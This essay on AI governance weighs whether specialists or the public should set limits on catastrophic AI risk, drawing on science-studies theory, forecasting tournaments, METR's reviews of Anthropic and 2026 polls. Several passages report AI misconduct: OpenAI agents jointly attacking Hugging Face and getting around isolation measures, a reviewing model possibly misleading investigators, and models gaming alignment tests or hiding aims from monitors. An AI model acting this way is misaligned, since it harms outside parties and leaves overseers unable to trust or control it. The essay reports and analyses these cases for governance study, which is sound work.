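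OpenAI controlled what even these specialists could see. It set the dates that the investigation covered, and its agreement with them limited them to seven questions. They could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well the safeguards had worked. They also could not run the model behind about 95% of the activity, which OpenAI had locked away. They had so much material that they left most of the reading to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. It made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

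The investigators stand by their conclusions but disclose that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that the wish not to discourage future invitations affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. In a comment on the report's LessWrong page, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader objected that no other industry would call such an investigation independent. The findings therefore support relying on specialists who have access, which a company can currently grant, limit or refuse.

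### Technical standing without a vote on everything

Collins and Evans, the sociologists whose term "experience-based expertise" covers the Cumbrian farmers, also wrote an influential case for limiting who takes part in technical decisions. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) separates two problems. The problem of legitimacy arises when a closed group of qualified experts makes decisions that the public has no reason to accept. By 2002, social scientists had spent decades showing that the group was too small. The problem of extension is how far to widen participation. Collins and Evans worried that their colleagues had left no grounds for setting any limit, and so no reason to value the advice of people who know a subject.

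Their solution depends on two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise know enough to do the work of a field and add to it. People with interactional expertise can discuss the work intelligently with those who do it, but cannot do it themselves. The Cumbrian farmers had contributory expertise, but they struggled to get the scientists to listen because they lacked interactional expertise. The AIDS activists learned the researchers' language and then got them to listen.

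Collins and Evans distinguish specialists from everyone else, regardless of formal qualifications. A scientist speaking outside their specialism counts as a member of the public. On this view, a famous machine learning researcher has no special standing on whether a pathogen would spread, while a self-taught hobbyist who has spent years getting past chatbots' safeguards may belong among the experts on safeguards. Governments that consult "AI experts" as a single group make the mistake Collins and Evans describe.

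They also distinguish having knowledge from having a stake. Suppose that London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have owned the sheep and had a right to be heard about them, but the farmers would still have had all the knowledge. People can express their wishes through a survey or a representative, but they have to exercise a skill themselves.

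Two crash tests from 1984 show why Collins and Evans sometimes want less public involvement. Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask used to carry spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman presented this as proof of safety. Other experts noticed that the wagon holding the flask had no wheels and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels or rails could have made the damage worse. Later that year, American agencies crashed an airliner carrying a fuel designed to reduce fires. Viewers saw a huge blaze and newspapers declared the fuel a failure, although experts thought the crash had been harsher than planned and that some passengers could have escaped.

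Viewers could not interpret either test, but many seem to have distrusted the chairman anyway. People without technical knowledge can often judge whether a speaker is consistent, honest or self-interested, an ability Collins and Evans call "discrimination". Dramatic demonstrations of AI misbehaviour call for the same caution. A minister who watches a model deceive its tester may not know how many attempts the researchers made or what they told the model to do, but can still ask who paid for the demonstration.

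None of this entitles specialists to make the political decision. Collins and Evans point out that experts and the public may differ on what risk is acceptable, and they expect the balance between technical and political judgement to depend on the type of science. Where specialists will eventually agree, political judgement plays a smaller part as they do. In what Collins and Evans call historical sciences, such as long-term climate forecasting, specialists may never agree, because the system is too complex to model and nobody can run it twice. The uncertainty is greater when people's own decisions change the outcome.

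Testing whether a model can break into a particular computer is close to ordinary laboratory science. Predicting whether humanity will lose control of AI looks much more like what Collins and Evans call reflexive historical science, in which people's actions affect the outcome being predicted, because companies and governments will react to each warning. Their scheme therefore leaves a large and lasting role for politics in handling the danger that specialists most often cite when arguing for deference to experts.

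### The choice of question

Two well-known critics thought Collins and Evans had conceded too much to experts. Jasanoff, in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), argued that participation not only collects missing expertise but also lets people hold experts to account and challenge how they have defined a problem. Brian Wynne, who had studied the Cumbrian farmers, replied in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) that Collins and Evans treated public issues as factual questions. For example, someone who objects to genetically modified crops may want to know who will control the seed, or who will take responsibility if something unexpected happens, and an official's assurance that the food is safe to eat answers neither question.

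Collins and Evans partly anticipated this, since they accept that specialists may receive questions that do not match the public's concerns. They would probably treat the choice of question as political. But someone has already made that choice if citizens join only after specialists have produced an estimate.

The seven questions at OpenAI, for example, covered how the agents had collaborated and what they were thinking, and OpenAI added one about whether the design of the test had contributed. The list did not include whether OpenAI should have been running tens of thousands of such agents at once, which one of Hugging Face's customers might ask first. METR had earlier proposed broader questions about training and worse behaviour in other circumstances. The limits came from the company's agreement with the specialists, some of whom had wanted to know more.

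Jasanoff and Wynne give good reasons for involving the public early, but much weaker ones for asking it to answer a technical question once everyone agrees on what the question is. For example, people who can read an AI agent's records should determine whether the agent altered them.

### Whether competence gives a right to decide

A defender of the specialists might want them to decide political questions as well as technical ones. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the old argument for rule by the knowledgeable, which philosophers call epistocracy. The argument starts from the premises that political questions have true answers and that only a small elite knows them. If those who know the answers should rule, then the elite should rule.

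The philosopher Jason Brennan defends a form of rule by the knowledgeable without relying on the idea that knowledge gives a right to rule. He starts with juries. If jurors convict a woman because they are prejudiced against Romanians, to use an example from the blog Practical Ethics, their verdict has no authority. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, derives a "competence principle" from cases like this. When a decision has high stakes and is imposed on the people it affects, competent and reasonable people must make it in a competent and reasonable way. Brennan thinks elections with universal suffrage violate this principle. The principle seems to apply even more clearly to a decision that could lead to a million deaths.

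Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes Brennan's reply to the charge that he commits the expert/boss fallacy. He agrees that a nutritionist may not force anyone to follow a diet. He claims that incompetence can disqualify people from exercising power over others, not that knowledge entitles anyone to it.

Brennan's principle is the best philosophical support for the specialists, but it does not fully justify leaving the decision to them. Even if it disqualified an ignorant public, a company's scientists would still need to be competent at the whole decision, including its moral side. The principle also counts against an executive who overrules those scientists without understanding the tests. Jurors in a murder trial are ordinary people who don't need a pathologist's expertise. They have to listen to the pathologist and weigh the evidence honestly, and nobody proposes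 that the pathologist should deliver the verdict. Brennan's jury analogy therefore supports giving a public body time and good evidence at least as well as it supports replacing that body. He also concedes that restricting the vote is unjust, though he considers it the lesser injustice.

The political scientist Robert Dahl examined the moral side of such decisions in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He chose nuclear weapons because few subjects are as complex or threaten as many people, which makes them one of the strongest cases for what he calls guardianship, or rule by a qualified few. Dahl (1985) explains in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture adapted from the book, that guardians would need moral understanding, instrumental knowledge of how the world works, and enough virtue to put the common good above their own. Weapons specialists have instrumental knowledge, but Dahl sees no reason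 to think they are better than other people at deciding whether a country may threaten to kill millions of civilians, or when it should surrender.

One of Dahl's examples is a choice between two strategies. The first gives a good chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but a war would kill almost everyone in the United States. The second makes war more likely, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of war is 10% under the first and 50% under the second. The expected loss is then 10% of the population under the first (0.10 × 100%) and 12.5% under the second (0.50 × 25%). Someone who wants to minimise expected deaths would choose the first, but someone who cares most about the nation's survival would choose the second. A specialist can improve the estimates of 10% and 50%, but Dahl argues that there is no "expert" answer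 to the choice.

Experts may not even be more consistent than other people. Dahl describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain option, but when the researchers described the same outcomes in different words, most preferred the gamble. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

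Dahl does not object to using experts, but he distinguishes delegating authority, which the people can take back, from giving it up permanently, as guardianship would require. A defender of guardianship could reply that some mistakes about AI would be just as permanent, and that the right to dismiss an adviser is worth little after human extinction. This is a strong reason for caution but a weaker reason for preferring guardians, because they could make permanent mistakes too.

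Under Estlund's test of general acceptability, an objection to the experts' claim counts unless it comes from a disqualified point of view, such as a crazy or vicious one. Someone who distrusts AI safety specialists because many share the same funders and training is neither crazy nor vicious, even if the specialists are right. The specialists' claim to decide how much danger everyone should bear would therefore fail the test. A virologist's claim to know whether a plan for growing a virus would work should pass, because hardly any reasonable person would deny it. Estlund conjectures that no ranking of people by political knowledge would be acceptable, but this does not rule out deferring to experts on narrower technical questions.

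Caplan objected on Cato Unbound that the test of general acceptability comes close to a circular defence of democracy. Anyone who agrees with him still has to answer Dahl's objection, which does not depend on that test.

### Which of the five arguments survive

The technical argument holds for estimating risk. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have worked out why its agents attacked Hugging Face, and none of the philosophers gives a reason to put that question to a vote. But the argument does not justify leaving specialists to decide how much risk is acceptable, for the reason Dahl gives, or what to investigate, for the reasons Jasanoff and Wynne give.

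Some evidence is too dangerous to publish, but a company's own specialists need not be the only people who see it, since a government can let cleared inspectors or legislators read it in private. People can also decide that a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths is too high without learning how to make the pathogen that could cause them. Companies also have other reasons for secrecy. When Wijk and colleagues explain why OpenAI removed material from their report, the reason is usually to protect OpenAI's intellectual property. The public therefore needs someone outside the company who can judge whether withheld details are dangerous or just commercially valuable.

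Urgency is a good argument for letting specialists stop something risky. On 11 July, participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the shared channel to more than 90% within hours, and nobody could have consulted the public in that time. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last. But starting something risky is seldom as urgent. Heavy activity by agents had already caused an outage at OpenAI on 4 July. The company paused some of its evaluations, replaced the affected system and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents were communicating through the replacement. A rule written months earlier could have specified what OpenAI had to prove before restarting, without slowing the response to an emergency.

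The public's lack of lived experience is a weaker argument for deferring to specialists than it first appears, because specialists have not lived through a loss of control either. Their forecasts also lack the long practice that makes a farmer or a surgeon worth trusting. Some people do have experience with parts of a catastrophe. Hugging Face's engineers have now dealt with an attack by hundreds of AI agents, and hospital staff who have worked through a cyberattack know what fails first when the computers go down. These people count as experts in Collins and Evans's sense. Everyone else still has a political claim to a say in decisions, which does not depend on experience.

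Universal exposure to catastrophic risk supports an equal say for everyone rather than deference to specialists, because if nobody has a special claim, specialists do not have one either. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* similarly argues that because the use of nuclear weapons would affect people around the world, all those people should have a say, which no single country's government can provide. The argument from universal exposure does succeed against a trade union or a neighbourhood group that wants a veto over catastrophic risk in particular, but it overlooks how unequally people share the benefits. An AI researcher with company stock faces the same pandemic as a farm worker but has much more to gain from taking the risk.

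### Experts estimate the risk and the public sets the limit

These results suggest a compromise in which specialists estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, and the public, directly or through representatives, decides how much of that risk to accept. Starr made a similar distinction, and in Koessler and colleagues' procedure, a regulator first sets the limit. Collins and Evans's separation of technical and political rights offers a rationale for this division, which would require several things that AI governance mostly lacks.

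Besides setting a risk limit, the public body needs to decide in advance how to combine specialists' estimates and how much uncertainty to tolerate. These choices raise the problem of inductive risk in another form. Suppose a model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, and ten specialists assess a new model. Nine put the added risk at 1 in 100,000 and one puts it at 1 in 100. The median estimate is a tenth of the limit, but the average is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. If the specialists choose which figure to report, they decide whether the model passes.

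It also has to help choose which harms specialists estimate, or the framing problem returns. The limit has to cover what companies do with models before release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that mainly drove the attack as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so a limit on public release alone would not have covered it.

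Specialists need access that does not depend on a company's goodwill. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. The LessWrong reader who criticised the terms at OpenAI went further and proposed a law forcing companies to accept investigators with the powers of America's National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. These investigators could choose their own dates and questions. Someone other than the company should still judge which findings are too dangerous to publish.

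Specialists should be able to order an immediate halt when a risk estimate suddenly rises, as long as the order expires unless a public body renews it. This condition keeps their power delegated, in Dahl's sense. Neither specialists alone nor an executive should ever be able to grant permission to go ahead above the limit. The law must also require action when an estimate exceeds the limit, because otherwise a company could consult both the experts and the public and still release the model.

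It is harder to say which public should set the limit. A legislature in California can bind the companies in its jurisdiction, but it cannot consent on behalf of people in Kenya or Britain, who would face the same pandemic. An international limit would be fairer but would take much longer to agree on. Until one exists, a national limit gives some of the people at risk more say than they have when companies set their own limits.

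The arrangement also needs estimates precise enough to compare with a limit. The ten specialists' estimates in the example differed by a factor of 1,000. If real specialists disagree that much about the same model, a limit of 1 in 10,000 will fall between their estimates, and the decision will depend on which specialists the public has reason to believe.

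## How reliable specialist judgement of catastrophic risk has been

A legislator who receives ten estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000 can't repeat the specialists' work to see who is right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed this predicament in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice has to choose between experts who contradict each other, without knowing enough to judge the subject directly. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that the novice can still use:

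- the experts' arguments, including how well each answers the other's
- whether other experts agree
- credentials and other people's assessments of the experts
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thought track records may be the novice's best guide. Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens when an astronomer said it would. Forecasters of AI risk now have a short track record of this kind.

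### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts, most of them specialists in a particular threat such as AI, pandemics or nuclear war, and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and could then revise them. They could earn bonuses for writing persuasive reasons and for predicting what other participants would say, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023).

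| Median estimate, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

A catastrophe here means that at least 10% of people die within five years. The experts' and superforecasters' estimates were closest for nuclear war and furthest apart for AI, where the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

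Four months of discussion barely changed this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more when no result will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also thought other people's long-range estimates were higher than they were.

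The tournament's format may partly explain why the disagreement persisted. Participants later recalled waiting more than a week for replies and struggling with hurried notes from mostly anonymous teammates. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. Better conversations might have changed more minds, so the tournament does not prove that discussion cannot resolve the disagreement.

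The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Perhaps people with alarming views of AI were more likely to take part, or people who study the danger join the movement because of what they find. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that their estimates reflected their general outlook as well as their knowledge of AI.

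### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 tournament questions whose answers were known at the time. Four of these questions concerned AI's results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The figures below are the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
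|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This is limited evidence for trusting the experts' 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38%, because the four scores rose together as models improved and so amount to closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

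The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts predicted that machines would remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did, and the superforecasters predicted 32 times as much. The experts may expect most technologies to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI.

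Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, even when experts answered questions in their own fields. Individual forecasters could not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. A legislator may therefore do better to pool estimates than to rely on one expert, though even the pooled forecasts did not beat extending the current trend.

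Forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term catastrophic risk. A novice therefore can't use the track record to choose between the estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

More evidence should come in 2030, when the next group of forecasts can be scored. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The institute also planned to survey a panel of experts repeatedly about AI progress, which should produce a longer record than a single tournament can.

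### Questions with and without feedback

Specialists can improve their judgement when they soon find out that they were wrong. Questions about AI risk differ greatly in this respect.

| Question | When specialists learn the answer |
|---|---|
| Can the model complete this task? | Minutes or days after they run the test |
| Will AI reach a certain score by a certain year? | Within a few years |
| Does the model have harmful aims that it hides during tests? | Perhaps never, unless it acts on them and someone notices |
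| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | Too late to be useful |

Forecasters of extinction get almost no feedback on their accuracy, whereas an evaluator who wrongly expects a model to solve a problem can discover the mistake the same day. If the danger is spread evenly between 2022 and 2100, the 3% estimate of extinction by 2100 implies a 99.84% chance that humanity survives the first four years, and the 0.38% estimate implies a 99.98% chance. Surviving those years therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.001.

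Specialists get some feedback from smaller incidents. They learned a good deal from the attack on Hugging Face about how AI agents get around isolation measures, but they could not tell from it how likely a much worse event is.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss of control "nascent" and considers even that word generous. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on a test of its alignment (how closely its aims match its developers' intentions) because training has taught it to game the test. Cotra worries that plans to audit companies' safety claims are premature given the state of the science, since companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify or refute.

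### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In October 2026, METR published an outside check on one of these harder judgements, Anthropic's conclusion in its August risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop most of the remaining dangers. It acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

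In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the section's conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. Limited ability stops being a protection once a company trains a more capable system.

The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk, which makes a finding of low risk much less informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. The method produces a finding of low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 80% of the time when it is high. That finding should lower the reader's estimate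 only from 20% to 17%.

METR saw more evidence than the public did. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the company withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

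METR had much deeper access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but it could share less of what it saw. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

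In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Specialists with access to the same confidential report could therefore agree about the level of risk and still differ over whether the models had crossed the warning threshold.

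### How far specialists agree

Goldman gives no extra weight to experts who merely repeat one another's views, and experts in a field as closely connected as AI safety are at risk of doing this.

Safety researchers agree fairly often on which research looks promising. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement on 92 pairs of safety proposals and estimated that humans would match the experts' choices 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Two experts who err independently would agree that often if each were right about 87% of the time. But the correct choices aren't known, and experts who share a mistake can agree and both be wrong.

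A novice would gain little by asking a chatbot to choose between the proposals. The best AI model in the study matched the experts 60% of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it.

Experts disagree more on larger questions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the field's best-known catastrophe scenario, in which a misaligned AI system seizes control. Two explicitly rejected it. One of them, Alex Turner, pointed out that language models usually understand from a few words what a user wants, and he thought an AI system would take over only if a person asked it to.

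Other interviewees worried more about dangers other than an AI takeover. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and the chance of extreme and permanent inequality at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems unable to follow social and legal rules would destroy the trust on which banks and courts depend. These differences affect which policies people favour. Belrose supported models that anyone can download because they would spread power more widely, while another interviewee saw the misuse of such models as the main existential threat. Seven people emphasised regulation, and two others were unenthusiastic about it.

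The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, which may have made the field look more divided than it was. But everyone interviewed already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a historically influential safety organisation, was available. The Hugging Face attack has since provided evidence against one view expressed in the interviews, that AI systems do serious harm only on request, although the agents involved showed no sign of seeking control of the world. The 2025 Delphi study suggests that experts still disagree about which danger matters most.

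### Arguments, credentials and interests

Goldman suggests that novices who can't follow a technical argument watch how the experts handle the dispute, for example whether one answers every objection while the other keeps repeating the original claim. This evidence is useful but easy to misjudge, since a confident speaker can reply quickly to an objection without answering it. In the tournament, people with months to study the arguments and a financial reason to persuade one another mostly kept their original views, so a legislator at a two-hour hearing is unlikely to find the exchange more decisive.

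Credentials helped even less in the tournament. Analysts classified the experts by their publications and work history, much as a government might, yet these experts were no more accurate on short-term questions than superforecasters without such credentials. A biologist's training is an excellent reason to trust their reading of a laboratory protocol, but a much weaker reason to trust their risk estimate for 2100.

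Outsiders can examine experts' interests without understanding the science, provided that the experts disclose them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

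These ties give METR a reason to be gentle, since it depends on Anthropic's goodwill, so its agreement with the company is less persuasive and its criticism more so. People who warn of catastrophe may also gain funding and reputation if others believe them, so a novice should not discount only the reassuring estimates.

Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes leaving Anthropic for METR and warns that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Leaving makes the warning seem more sincere and harder to dismiss as marketing for Anthropic, but it does not show that the warning is correct. The move also gives METR another personal connection to a company it reviews.

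### What follows from weak forecasts

None of Goldman's tests gives a novice a good reason to trust a particular estimate of extinction risk. This weakens the case for deferring to specialists, since deference makes sense only if their judgement is good. But it does not show that anyone else's judgement is better. The Forecasting Research Institute found that educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant on the short-term questions, at about the 3rd percentile.

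The public's estimates of extinction risk also depend heavily on how researchers ask. In one of the institute's surveys, people gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than in percentages. An employee of the institute suspected that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but the tournament had not tested this. Opinion polls are therefore a poor way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Citizens may still be good judges of how much risk to accept, because that judgement is not a forecast.

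Uncertainty about the forecasts may itself favour caution. Holly Elmore, one of the 17 people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, said she would assume AI could cause such problems unless she knew why it could not, and that she found this possibility unacceptable. Taken literally, this standard would forbid almost any powerful technology. A more workable approach weights each estimate by how likely it is to be right. Suppose a legislator is 90% confident in the superforecasters' figure for extinction caused by AI and gives the experts' figure the other 10%. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.38% + 0.1 × 3%, or about 0.64%. The experts' figure accounts for nearly half of this, although the legislator thinks it is probably wrong.

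Disagreement between experts does not always affect whether a risk exceeds a regulator's limit. The superforecasters' 0.38%, spread evenly over 78 years, is about 1 in 20,000 a year. HSE's limit, extended to a million deaths, was 1 in 100 million a year. The superforecasters' estimate is about 5,000 times that limit and the experts' is about 40,000 times, even though extinction would kill thousands of times more than a million people. A looser limit might be fair for AI as a whole than for one industrial site, but a regulator would have to loosen it at least 5,000-fold before it mattered which group was right.

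Caution has downsides that these figures don't include. A delay could keep a useful medicine from patients, and a country that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead. The case for waiting is strongest when specialists can use the time to get better evidence, for example by testing whether a company's monitoring catches deliberately planted misbehaviour, and weaker when another six months would leave them just as uncertain.

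## What members of the public decide when they are asked

Surveys can measure what citizens want done about a risk, though they don't equip citizens to forecast it. American pollsters ran such surveys repeatedly in 2026, collecting quick answers from large samples. Citizens' assemblies take longer and involve a few dozen people, who are chosen by lottery and hear evidence before making recommendations.

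### The 2026 polls

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll of 1,502 registered voters that a new organisation commissioned in September 2026. The organisation's founder, Alex Bores, had become a main target of the AI industry while running unsuccessfully for Congress in New York. When asked whether ordinary Americans or Silicon Valley billionaires should determine how AI develops, voters of both parties chose ordinary Americans. That contrast makes the choice easy, and it leaves out regulators, elected politicians and independent specialists, who are more serious alternatives to the public. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about, which gives politicians little reason to act on their answer.

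Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls with different wording.

| Poll (2026) | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety | 77% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |
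| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast in the US | 64% |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Companies should stop or slow down | 55% |

The Quinnipiac and CBS polls, taken about a week apart, both offered four choices, from stopping to speeding up. Their results differ by 22 percentage points, of which sampling error accounts for only about four. Events during that week or differences in how the pollsters recruited people may explain some of the gap, but the wording probably matters too. Quinnipiac's first two options applied to "powerful AI systems" and lasted only "until their safety can be evaluated". Under those terms, 30% chose to stop, compared with 12% in the CBS poll, which set no end to the halt. Quinnipiac's respondents also had to guess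 how long an evaluation takes. Some may have imagined a few weeks, although METR doubts that current methods would detect a higher risk from misaligned models.

Questions that state a trade-off are more informative. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even when told that the United States might lose its lead to China. Respondents gave up nothing by answering, however, and they might feel differently if a delay held up a medicine they needed.

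Americans are less sure who should be in charge. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents picked the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency (33%), AI companies (21%) and an international organisation (21%). This complicates the critics' case, since many people who distrust the companies would give the job to specialists. But slightly more than half of respondents did not include independent experts among their three choices. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports a Fox News poll from December 2025 that also found little agreement on who should regulate.

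The polls are good evidence that most Americans want more caution than they think they are getting. They also show distrust, since 74% told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A legislator could reasonably treat both findings as a mandate to regulate, but neither provides a risk threshold. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but someone could be concerned whether they thought the chance of extinction was 3% or 0.38%. None of the five questions on pace asked how large a chance would be acceptable, and a number alone would mean little, because people's estimates change so much depending on whether they give them as odds or percentages.

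### A citizens' assembly in Switzerland

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. EPFL's AI centre organised the event with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, an association that specialises in deliberation and selection by lottery, designed the process.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers invited people at 7,000 random addresses supplied by the Federal Statistical Office, and 734 answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177, or 2.5% of those invited, were willing and available to attend all four days. The organisers then chose the members from these volunteers by a lottery weighted to match the population more closely.

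| | Answered the survey | Volunteered | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Furthest right politically (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The lottery corrected much of the measurable bias, but it could not correct for every difference between people who give up two weekends and their neighbours. The members were unusually regular voters, for example.

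The participants spent the first day learning about AI, comparing their own uses of it and agreeing rules for discussion. Nobody gave them a specific decision to make. Over the remaining days they chose the five issues they considered most important and wrote 20 proposals. The issues were the role of the state, access and education, work, the labelling of human creations, and responsible practices. They asked for a federal AI office, action against cybercrime, and limits on AI systems that make decisions autonomously. None of the issues concerned how large a chance of catastrophe Switzerland should accept, although 63% of those surveyed beforehand were very or extremely concerned about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable.

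The survey took place before the assembly, so it cannot show whether the four days changed anyone's mind. The AI research centre that hosted the event also had an interest in one of the recommendations, a call for long-term research funding. The members may have wanted that regardless, since 57% of survey respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. Still, the recommendation would be easier to accept if the organiser had nothing to gain from it.

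The universities could not make the Swiss authorities respond. The members presented their proposals "in the hope that they will be well received".

### Who sets the question and who has to answer

Sponsors can influence an assembly without altering any votes. In October 2023, Meta paid for a deliberative poll on chatbots, and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab designed it. More than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States answered a survey, read briefing materials, talked in small groups, questioned experts and then answered the same survey again. Participants generally became more favourable to AI. Most accepted that a chatbot could use their past conversations or behave like a human, as long as users were told.

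Learning about a technology may simply make it less frightening, but Meta also chose the topic. Participants discussed how a chatbot should behave, and a group that spent the weekend discussing whether Meta should build more powerful models might have come away feeling differently. Meta was free to use or ignore the results.

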